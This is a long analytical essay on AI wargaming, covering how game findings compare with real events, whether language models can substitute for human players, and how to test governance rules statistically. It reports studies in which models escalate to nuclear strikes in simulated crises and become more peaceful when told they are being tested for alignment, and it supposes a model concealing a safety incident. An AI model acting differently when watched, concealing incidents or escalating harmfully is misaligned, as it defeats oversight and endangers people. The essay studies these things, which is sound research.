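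In the games, no team held back over imminent safety concerns. That finding was about AI that transforms society as much as farming did, which GPT-6.1 Astra isn't, so the two-week pause doesn't strictly contradict it. A game with two-year turns also wouldn't show a pause that short. But it would be wrong to conclude from the games that companies under competitive pressure never stop for safety. Real companies also faced an actual victim that had made the attack public, which the players didn't.

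The national blocs in the games partly match those in the real world. In the games, players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with Washington but deceived it more often. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the heads of six American technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, which looks like a bloc forming. Outsiders can't yet verify whether the companies are deceiving the government, or most of what the facilitators say about espionage.

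Real governments have been slow to act, as governments were in the games. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The American accord came more than two months after the Hugging Face attack and isn't legally enforceable.

The facilitators also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements. This fits with Trump revoking his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. But in September 2026 he agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the games, such talks often came at the end, under time pressure, and usually failed. It's too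 early to know whether this dialogue will do better.

The claim that cooperation usually requires intervention from above fits real events least well. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. No government had ordered either company to do so, and within two days Trump had rejected guardrails on AI. However, the companies didn't fully agree. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow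 down.

A defender of the games could instead count these events as a success. The facilitators also reported that companies emphasise safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and the September promises might turn out to be an example. So the same events count against one of the paper's patterns but, on a cynical reading, support another.

Matching a game's findings to events in hindsight is weak evidence, mainly because vague findings can seem to fit whatever happens. The paper lists twelve clusters of recurring behaviour, half of them with several parts and none with a date or threshold. If each cluster were vague enough to have a 70 per cent chance of seeming to fit, we would expect eight or nine matches even if the games had taught nobody anything. Some of the behaviours were also visible before July 2024. AI companies were already competing fiercely and governments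 were already behind, so a well-informed person who had never played could have written much of the same list.

Mismatches between games and reality can be just as hard to interpret. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's chip factories. It hasn't done so in reality, but a one-in-three risk spread evenly over four two-year turns would be only about 10 per cent per turn. We should therefore expect two years without such an attack, whether or not the players were behaving like Chinese leaders.

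As with forecasts of technology, a fairer test would use dated statements, such as "before 2029, no leading AI company will delay a finished model by six months for safety reasons". The facilitators would write twenty based on the games, and AI policy experts who had never played would write another twenty. Once the dates had passed, people who didn't know which list a statement came from would judge whether it had come true. If the experts' statements were as accurate, the games would have added nothing to what informed people already believed about how companies and governments behave.

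## Can language models stand in for human players?

Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of officials can have a language model play them instead, which appears to solve the problem of small samples. They give the model a prompt containing the briefing, the role and the rules, and it replies with its moves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expect to get hundreds of runs this way in a few hours, whereas a few dozen human games would take months.

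Wargames played by language models could support a claim about models ("this model uses nuclear weapons when it is losing") or a claim about people ("governments use nuclear weapons when they are losing"). For the claim about models, researchers need evidence that the model would behave the same way outside the test. For the claim about people, they need evidence that the model behaves as people do, which is much harder to get.

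Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models tell us only about models. They see wargaming as a method for studying human judgement, so they consider "AI wargaming" a category error. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that these games reveal little about how humans would fight. But they want to call them wargames because they expect AI to take part in real strategic decisions.

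AI safety games often include an AI as a character. Adler played the AI in the AI 2027 role-play. A language model might be a more natural choice for the part, but a current model would still be playing a role when told to act like a superintelligence, and it may just repeat what people have written about superintelligence.

### A thousand runs of the same bias

League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher with a thumb on the scale. Running the model many times makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias, just as weighing a steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still a few ounces too high.

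Suppose 40 per cent of human teams would launch a strike in some crisis, and a model playing the same part launches one 60 per cent of the time. After 20 runs with 12 strikes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 to 81 per cent, which includes the human rate. After 1,000 runs with 600 strikes, the interval is 57 to 63 per cent, so the extra runs have made the analyst confident in the wrong answer.

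A simple formula shows how much a biased model is worth:

typical error² = bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ number of runs

Here p is the rate at which the players, human or model, choose the action. With enough runs the last term vanishes, but the bias stays. Human teams drawn at random from the people we care about have no bias in this sense, so their typical error depends only on the number of runs. If 40 per cent of them would strike, we can work out how many human runs are as accurate as an unlimited number of model runs:

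| Model's bias | Equivalent number of human runs |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 96 |
| 10 percentage points | 24 |
| 20 percentage points | 6 |
| 30 percentage points | about 3 |

Seven human runs would give a more accurate estimate than a million runs of a model with a 20-point bias. A model with a 5-point bias would be very useful, but researchers can't tell how biased a model is until they compare its results with those of human players.

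As with human players, a comparison between two conditions can still be right if the model is equally biased in both, but researchers also have to check against human play that the bias is equal.

### Nuclear war, mostly

Most of the evidence comes from nuclear crises, not AI crises. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented nations. Each game began from one of three situations, including a neutral one and an invasion. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison.

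In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts. They gave both groups a crisis between the United States and China around Taiwan, in which a new autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also responded little to differences between opponents. All the models in these two studies are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a warning.

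Payne's own study, from February 2026, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from total surrender to full nuclear war.

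At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Full nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

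GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game to both rivals. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its games against the other models. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

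League and Dawson expected something similar when they ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war, and they avoided it again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

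### Is it the training or the game?

Panda and Reddie attribute language models' tendency to escalate to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials may express much more doubt in private conversations, but few of those reach the internet. A model trained on public text would therefore learn much more about escalating than about backing down.

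Payne also considers the training data, but he puts more weight on a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. He uses this stage mainly to explain GPT-5.2's restraint, although Panda and Reddie present it as his explanation for escalation. He thinks the restraint works as a high threshold for escalation, which the model can still cross when defeat is near.

League and Dawson suspect that the design of Payne's game explains how its players behaved. Payne's players had set victory conditions and chose moves from a menu, whereas theirs could initially set their own goals and described their moves freely throughout. One of Payne's transcripts supports this explanation. In it, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its instructions, which included the line "this opportunity may not come again", a fairly plain prompt to act quickly.

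Neither theory alone explains Payne's results, which depended on both the model and the scenario. In the same scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached the threat of a full-scale strike within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 was also far more aggressive in some scenarios than in others.

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. The simplest forms of the rival explanations predict different patterns of escalation:

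| Version of the game | Training is responsible | The given goal is responsible | The menu is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free moves, players' own goals | High | Low | Low |
| Free moves, given goal | High | High | Low |
| Menu, players' own goals | High | Low | High |
| Menu, given goal | High | High | High |

A few hundred runs would probably be enough. With 100 runs of each version, researchers would have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50 to 70 per cent.

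Somebody should run this experiment soon, but it would leave part of the dispute open. If nuclear war occurred only in the versions that assign the model a goal, Panda and Reddie could still argue that the training data explains why a model treats "resolve the dispute on your terms" as permission to use nuclear weapons. Testing that would require several models with different training, which League and Dawson leave for a later study. Researchers should also give the same goal to human teams. If the humans launched nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the escalation would be due to the game rather than anything specific to AI.

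The same problem could easily arise in games about an AI race. Intelligence Rising has formal conditions for winning, and a model that reads them and races for AGI may only be following the rules.

League and Dawson are just as critical of games with human players. They say most of the analytic wargames they have reviewed (those designed like experiments) didn't adequately quantify statistical significance, allow for bias or include enough control games. They think other sciences wouldn't accept such small, uncontrolled samples. They don't name the games, so readers can't check the claim, but it is certainly true of most AI safety games with published results. They also accept that their own three cases can't settle anything.

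### Answers that depend on the wording

Language models can also change their decisions because of details that shouldn't matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese, the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent. The Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. Five of the models recommended launching nearly every time in any language, so they showed no effect of language.

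A researcher who tested only in English would have missed the restraint that appeared in Japanese. To predict a Japanese cabinet's decision, a researcher would have to decide which language gives the right answer, and could not determine that from the models' output.

Models also behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models were told that they were being tested for alignment, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. All 20 became less willing to start a war, and for nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. This is a serious problem for researchers who use wargames to predict how models would behave in real use, because a peaceful result may only show that the model had been told what the test was for. The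 paper recommends varying what the model is told about the test.

A language model may also repeat history it remembers from its training data. This is apparently why the model playing France in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Such memory makes it hard to test models on past decisions, the way Green tested his student role-players. He could exclude people who recognised the dispute, but a model may have read about all of his disputes, and disguising the names might not be enough. Researchers would do better to use decisions made after the model's training data ends.

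### Adversaries and assistants

The case for using models looks stronger when people still play some of the roles. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis that began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's waters near Svalbard. The prompt gave the model Russian priorities, weights for various institutions and a penalty for escalating.

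The simulated Russia presented the NATO players with a dilemma. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned oil exports from the Arctic and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some NATO players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others worried about losing the public argument. Human opponents could have created the same dilemma, but they are expensive and hard to find.

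Four experts on Russia, who hadn't played, then judged the moves. They and the players found much of the behaviour plausible but thought the simulated Russia was too calm and well organised. It never made a nuclear threat, and it suffered none of the corruption or breakdowns in communication that hamper the real Russian state. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on gas exports when Russia doesn't export gas there.

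Wolfe attributes ChatGPT's calm play partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and left out Vladimir Putin's temperament. That is probably right, but it means the game can't show whether ChatGPT can portray Russia accurately. If the designers added a taste for brinkmanship to the prompt, as Wolfe suggests, they would get more brinkmanship, and the experts might be happier with the model because it was repeating their own beliefs. Their approval is face validity, and Wolfe concedes that checking the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult". The game could still be a good way to put pressure on NATO officials, even if it doesn't forecast Russian behaviour well.

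The CIA's work with Snow Globe makes a smaller claim. Its aim was to find out how officers and AI could work together, and the team says it wasn't trying to replicate human specialists. In-Q-Tel, a company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe to play open-ended wargames with language models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked through a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Players could pick an assistant with a set character, such as a pacifist or an aggressor.

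Three-quarters of the participants who answered the survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This is encouraging, but probably only four of the six participants answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but their impression doesn't establish that it was. In earlier tests, a small model called Mistral 7B kept drifting towards diplomacy even when that contradicted its assigned character, so it would have made an aggressive leader more reasonable than intended.

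Panda and Reddie support using models to draft scenarios, suggest what an adversary might do, help facilitators judge unusual moves and search the notes afterwards. People need to check this work too, as Epstein's unstable AI adjudicators showed, but a draft scenario is far easier to check than a simulated president.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in matrix games, in which players argue about whether their actions would succeed. She points out that a human player may have a grudge against the facilitator or forget half the briefing, and that real decisions involve the same weaknesses. This is a good reason to expect models to differ from people, though "ever" seems too strong. Researchers could measure whether grudges and forgetfulness change the results.

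More capable models may not be better substitutes for human players. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and argues that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. If so, they could become worse substitutes even as they become excellent advisers, because they would play better than a tired minister would. According to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models reproduce aggregate human choices fairly well in simple economic games, but more capable models give less varied answers. Some studies also found models more cooperative and altruistic than people, while Lamparth and colleagues found them more aggressive, so no single correction for "AI bias" would work in every game.

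### How to check a substitute

Before using a model in place of people, researchers should run the same scenario with both. The human groups should resemble the people the model is meant to represent, and the humans and the model should get the same briefing, goals and options. Human teams also argue before they decide, so researchers should test the model both with a simulated discussion and with direct answers. The people coding the transcripts should not know which ones came from the model. In a game like Wolfe's, the experts would judge unlabeled moves for Russia, some made by the model and some by human players.

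Then they should compare all the choices, not just the average or the most dramatic one. Suppose human groups and a model both play the AI company that can hide a safety incident:

| What the company does | Human groups | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the public | 20% | 40% |
| Tells only the government | 20% | 0% |
| Tells nobody | 60% | 60% |

The model conceals as often as the human groups do, but it never goes to the government in private, an option that someone designing a reporting law would want to know about. One measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (20 + 20 + 0) ÷ 2, or 20 percentage points, which means that one in five of the model's decisions would have to change for the two columns to match. With 40 human groups, even a perfect substitute would typically look about 8 points off by chance, so a gap of 20 is worth worrying about.

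If the model fails, the researchers can rewrite the prompt until the model's results match those of the human players. They then need to test it again with new scenarios and new human groups, because a prompt adjusted to fit one set of results will fit those results. Forty groups of four already require 160 players, so the effort makes sense only if the researchers plan to use the model for many variations on the scenarios they tested. A model that passed on safety incidents might still play a president poorly during a blockade.

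The next step is to test how easily the models' answers change. Researchers can reword the prompt, translate it, reverse the order of the options, mention or hide the purpose of the test, and try models from other companies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' answers to nuclear dilemmas, includes prompts with the answers in different orders. If rewording the prompt changes the concealment rate by 30 points, a 10-point difference between two policies does not show that the policies have different effects.

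The results of these tests apply only to the model version tested. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which changes one rule at a time in a simple survival game for three AI agents, limits its findings to the seven versions it tested and calls for renewed certification because newer ones may behave differently. Payne saw strong similarities between his models and earlier ones from the same companies, so results may still have some value after a new version is released. But researchers should record the exact version and use it throughout a study. When the company replaces it, they should rerun the prompts, which costs little. They should also bring back human groups if the answers have changed or if they want to use the model for a new kind of decision.

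## Can a wargame show whether a governance framework works?

Researchers studying behaviour only need to describe what players did, but those testing a governance framework, such as a law, a treaty or a crisis plan, also need to work out what the players would have done without it.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the size of their AI training runs, and a diplomat wants to know whether to add a rule that lets each side inspect the other's data centres. A wargame could be used to support three claims about that rule. The easiest to establish is that the rule is usable, meaning that players understand it and manage to arrange an inspection before the crisis ends. It is harder to show that the rule changes behaviour, for instance by making players cheat less. The hardest to show is that the rule would make a real agreement last longer, which is what the diplomat cares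 about.

Large official exercises mostly test whether people can use a plan. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in June in which more than 5,000 people responded to simulated attacks on rail and sea transport. The EU used it to test its updated crisis response plan, the Blueprint, for the first time. An exercise like this can reveal that two agencies each think the other is in charge, which is useful because a plan must be usable to help. But if everyone works from the same plan, the exercise can't show whether they would have done worse with the old one.

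Some exercises take place before the framework exists. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran to gather lessons for a playbook on AI security incidents. This is a sensible way to write a playbook, but a plan will usually look good against the scenario it was based on, so testing it would require a new scenario and new players.

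Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on AI and animal welfare, ran into a similar problem in September 2025, when it brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw to test whether their strategies would survive rapid AI progress. They played a game adapted from the AI 2027 role-play. One participant said afterwards that the animal groups had come without a proper strategy, and that such games could be useful for testing strategies "once we have them". An agreement to pause AI development also collapsed during the game, but a single game without an inspection rule can't show whether such a rule would have saved it.

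### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Shamir and colleagues ran exercises for RAND Europe that show what a well-run game with senior officials can produce. They designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The players, acting as cabinet ministers, learned that criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks on a huge scale. Their government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it, so restraining the company would mean admitting a failure and turning on a firm they had treated as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model and few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and the ministers lost the leverage they had in the first turn.

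The three groups argued about mostly the same questions, such as when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries. Shamir and colleagues drew six priorities from these discussions. The last column of the table lists a possible test for each one.

| What the officials wanted | What they struggled with in the game | What a test could compare |
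|---|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds agreed in advance | They spent time debating what they were facing | Groups with and without a written threshold, in real crises and false alarms |
| Regular reviews of cyber defences | Agencies didn't know which systems were most exposed | Groups with and without a review that contains realistic mistakes |
| Independent experts to evaluate AI | They relied on the developer's account of its own model | Groups with their own fallible evaluators, and groups with only the developer's report |
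| Targeted crisis communications | Broad warnings and silence both seemed less useful than specific advice | Broad and specific warnings, sent to people playing hospitals and power companies |
| International frameworks that start quickly | Negotiations were too slow | A standing agreement and talks from scratch, with live players for other countries |
| A regular flow of information from developers | The developer chose what to share | Compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a live player who can hide things |

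The exercises give good evidence that officials in three countries felt these needs, but no evidence about whether meeting them would help, because no group played with the thresholds or the evaluators in place. A threshold could even be harmful. If ministers had agreed that a crisis begins when three hospitals go offline, they might wait to respond while attackers disabled two hospitals and a water company.

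The list is also fairly predictable. Officials in almost any simulated emergency would probably ask for clearer triggers, better information and faster help from allies. In this game, the designers gave them no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they were almost certain to ask for independent evaluators.

More runs of the same exercise wouldn't fix this, because the second turn was scripted. If one group with a written threshold declares a crisis within five minutes, while another without one argues for half an hour, an analyst could learn that the threshold is usable. If the organisers had randomly assigned the threshold across many groups, the analyst could also learn that it speeds up decisions. But the open-weight model arrives in the second turn either way, so the game can't show whether deciding faster helps.

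### When the adjudicator believes in the policy

In an open game the framework can affect what happens next, but somebody has to decide how. Suppose the Chinese team tries to hide a training run in each of four turns, and the agreement collapses if any attempt succeeds. A facilitator who trusts inspections might give the inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt. The agreement would then survive all four turns in about 66 per cent of games (0.9⁴). A more sceptical facilitator might set the chance at 60 per cent, and the agreement would survive in about 13 per cent of games. The players could behave identically in both cases. Rolling dice to settle each attempt doesn't remove the facilitator's influence, because the facilitator still chooses the odds.

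Facilitators needn't intend any of this. Somebody who has spent years arguing for inspections will naturally picture competent inspectors, and will rule accordingly.

A written rule would at least give every group the same odds of detecting a secret AI project. The organisers should take those odds from research on detecting such projects, then run some games with lower odds. If the agreement usually holds at 90 per cent and usually fails at 60, the diplomat has learned that the agreement's value depends on how well inspections work, which engineers can study much better than players can.

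It also helps if success depends on many small rulings. In the exercise about runaway AI agents that Epstein re-adjudicated, one published finding, that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 of the 378 rulings. It appeared in all nine games the first time each adjudicator was tried, and in eight of nine in the worst re-run. The finding that depended on 15 rulings was much less stable. Organisers should therefore be wary of a design in which a single ruling by the facilitator at the end decides whether the treaty survived.

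### A fair comparison

To test the inspection rule, organisers would run one scenario many times, half the time with the rule and half without it. The groups without it should get an equally long briefing on some other part of the agreement. Otherwise, any difference in results might come from the extra attention to cheating rather than from the rule itself.

Organisers should assign the rule to groups at random. If they choose the groups themselves, they may give it to the experienced officials who asked to try it, and then mistake the effect of those officials' skill for an effect of the rule. Researchers have used random assignment in military games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of language models with national security experts, randomly varied what each team was told about the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew. *Validation of Information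 Fusion* (2016) reports experiments on military software between 2004 and 2006, each with 20 to 30 wargames divided at random into a control group and a test group. Each game took 90 to 150 minutes, and the researchers finished each set in about two weeks.

The organisers need to define success before the first game. A good definition of "the agreement holds" would be that neither side has withdrawn or trained a model above the limit by the end of the last turn. Checking only for withdrawal would miss cases where both sides stay in the agreement but cheat. The organisers should also count the harm the rule does, such as false accusations and delays to permitted research, because a rule could meet this definition and still leave everyone worse off.

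Players also need a reason to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. A civil servant on a training day has no such motive and may feel that cheating would be rude. Organisers could offer a prize to any team that secretly exceeds the limit, and give teams time before play to plan how. The prize must be the same in both sets of games. Agreements will probably break more often under these conditions than they would in reality, but this is acceptable when testing an inspection rule, because the rule is meant for states that want to cheat.

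Organisers cannot hide the inspection rule from a facilitator who has to apply it, but they can divide the facilitator's job. One person runs the room. A second, elsewhere, rules on written descriptions of individual actions without knowing what the study is about. Organisers use a fixed table to determine whether inspectors catch a hidden training run. A third person judges the endings from logs with every mention of inspections removed.

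Before starting, the organisers should check that an agreement can both survive and collapse in each version of the game. Epstein recommends a similar check for AI evaluations, to show before any run that the alternative outcome is possible. If the rules make every agreement without inspections fail by the third turn, the organisers have already decided the result.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that the rule changes what happens in the game. To conclude that the rule would improve real outcomes, the diplomat would also have to believe that the game's detection odds were realistic and that its players resembled real officials.

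### Seven out of ten against three out of ten

Suppose the organisers do all this with ten games of each kind. The agreement holds in seven of the ten games with inspections and three of the ten without. Many after-action reports would present this as a clear success for inspections.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small groups, shows why that would be premature. The test assumes that the rule made no difference, so the same ten agreements would have held anyway and chance alone decided which games had inspections. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten games, out of twenty, in which the agreement holds. In 16,526 of them, at least seven of the ten are inspection games, and an equal number are at least as lopsided in the other direction. Together these make up about 18 per cent of the total, so p is about 0.18, while researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

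Inspections may still help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in survival rates runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of having no inspections to 67 points in favour of having them. Ten games of each kind were unlikely to settle the question, because even if inspections raised the survival rate from 30 to 70 per cent, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

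The organisers would need about 24 games of each kind, by the usual approximation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With Fisher's test, which is stricter, they would need about 29. But 40 points is a very large effect for one clause in a treaty. If inspections raised survival from 50 to 70 per cent, which would still be a valuable improvement, they would need about 93 games of each kind.

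Forty-eight games is a lot, although RAND has run about that many in a year across several scenarios. The organisers would need short games and several facilitators, each of whom should run equal numbers with and without the rule. A facilitator who is harsh on every agreement would then affect both sets of games equally. One who is harsh only on agreements without inspections would still distort the result, so the organisers also need the fixed detection table.

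### The nearest existing experiments

No published game appears to have compared AI governance rules this way with human players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closest. The experiment paired people in a simple race, with 338 participants in the main analysis. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

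The experimenters set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had committed in advance to comparing the two higher levels, expecting more risk to make people more careful, but found no significant difference. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90 per cent. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

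The setback was a feature of the technology, not a regulator's penalty. Still, a strict liability law also works by making developers bear more of the risk they create, so the result is a slight reason to doubt that this would be enough. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may well be right, but their experiment didn't test it, because the competition was the same in every version. A test would need another version in which, for instance, the two players share the prize.

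Other studies vary something closer to a rule but have no human players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play a regulator, a developer and a user, so the results are about language models. Epstein's exercise compared three standards for what the actors would accept as proof of an AI agent's intentions: its recorded reasoning, its behaviour alone, or its reasoning backed by a second source. Which standard to use is a governance question, but the players followed a fixed script, so none of them could look for a way round the standard.

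*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a comparison with human participants, which has not yet been run. Participants would face a simulated disinformation campaign, and the organisers would compare three methods of analysing it, including the paper's own. They would judge, among other things, whether participants' confidence was well calibrated and whether their response was proportionate. The plan is good because it tests whether decisions improve and doesn't assume that the paper's method will detect the campaign sooner.

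### Cheaper ways to reject a framework

An organiser who can't run 48 games can still show that a framework is bad, because that takes much less evidence than showing that it is good.

The least demanding method needs no players. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any government or company could do better for itself by acting differently. If the writer can't finish the story without having someone ignore their own interests for no reason, the proposal is flawed.

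The project found a fault in its own plan this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it. They also tried out AI liability in the world of AI 2027, where a company must decide whether to keep using an AI that it can't be sure is safe while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of lawsuits hardly affects that decision. The exercise refutes the idea that liability is a complete plan, though the project accepts a supporter's possible reply that liability is meant for other problems.

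Passing the test proves much less, as the AI Futures Project itself says, because a policy that works in one plausible story may fail in others. The writer also controls every character. In July 2026 the project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. In a wargame, someone playing the president might have tried that in the first turn. The project runs its own tabletop exercise partly because players who follow their roles' incentives tend to find moves that a writer would prefer to leave out.

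In a follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* calls for detailed scenarios of rival plans, including an indefinite halt and a single international AI project, and for versions of its own plan with one major feature changed. These would make comparison possible, provided that supporters of each rival plan write its scenario.

It would also be fairer to test a policy in a world that its author didn't invent. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), contains five scenarios that deliberately leave out UK government action, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop in Ottawa where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five futures. The report matches each future with a response, such as promoting adoption if AI progress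 stalls. An obvious next step would be to try each response in the other four futures, because nobody will know in advance which future they are in. Promoting adoption, for example, could be disastrous in the future where superintelligent AI escapes control.

Testing one clause at a time needs only a few players. To test a clause requiring that inspectors have access to any data centre within 72 hours, the organisers might give three people playing inspectors and three playing the host country an hour to use it, with the hosts trying to delay access. If the hosts manage to stall for a month in the game by disputing what counts as a data centre, the clause has failed as written, and one game is enough to show it. The games are short enough that organisers could also run a proper comparison, perhaps between a 72-hour deadline and a week. The method can't show how clauses work together. A strict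 deadline might pass its own test and still lead the host country to leave the whole agreement.

The last option is to have the same players play the game several times. Most AI games use players who have never seen the rules before, whereas real companies and governments have years to study a law and hire people to find its loopholes. If an agreement with inspections holds in a group's first game but fails in its third and fourth because the players have learned to split a large training run into small ones, that refutes the claim that the agreement will last.

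Repeated games by one group aren't independent, because players' experience in one game affects how they play the next. Fernández Domingos and Han found that people who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, and a team that has been cheated in one game will probably be more suspicious in the next. If every group played first without inspections and then with them, it would be impossible to tell whether inspections or experience had changed their behavior. Half the groups should therefore start with inspections and half without, and the details of the crisis should change each time so that players can't prepare for what happened in the last game.

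## Do wargames make decision-makers better prepared?

Players who learn over several games to split a large training run into small ones have become better at the game, but perhaps not at anything else. Organisers who use games for training claim more. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing given to players of Intelligence Rising, says the game will enable them to "pre-empt problems that may arise". For this to happen, players would have to learn something true, remember it until the problem arises, and then use it at work, a step trainers call transfer.

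Trainers in many fields evaluate courses at four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. The table applies these levels to an official who has played an AI wargame.

| Level | What it asks | Example | Evidence from AI games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants like the training and find it useful? | The official recommends the game to colleagues | Testimony and questionnaires |
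| Learning | Do they know more, or can they do more? | She knows who can order a data centre to disconnect | Organisers' impressions, and surveys without published results |
| Behaviour | Do they act differently at work? | She adds a night-time contact to her department's crisis plan | Apparently none published |
| Results | Does their organisation do better? | The department contains a real incident sooner | Apparently none published |

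Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. In 1997, George Alliger and colleagues pooled earlier studies of training and found almost no correlation between how much people enjoyed a course and how much they had learned by the end of it (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Ratings of a course's usefulness were slightly more informative, but their correlation with later performance at work was only 0.18.

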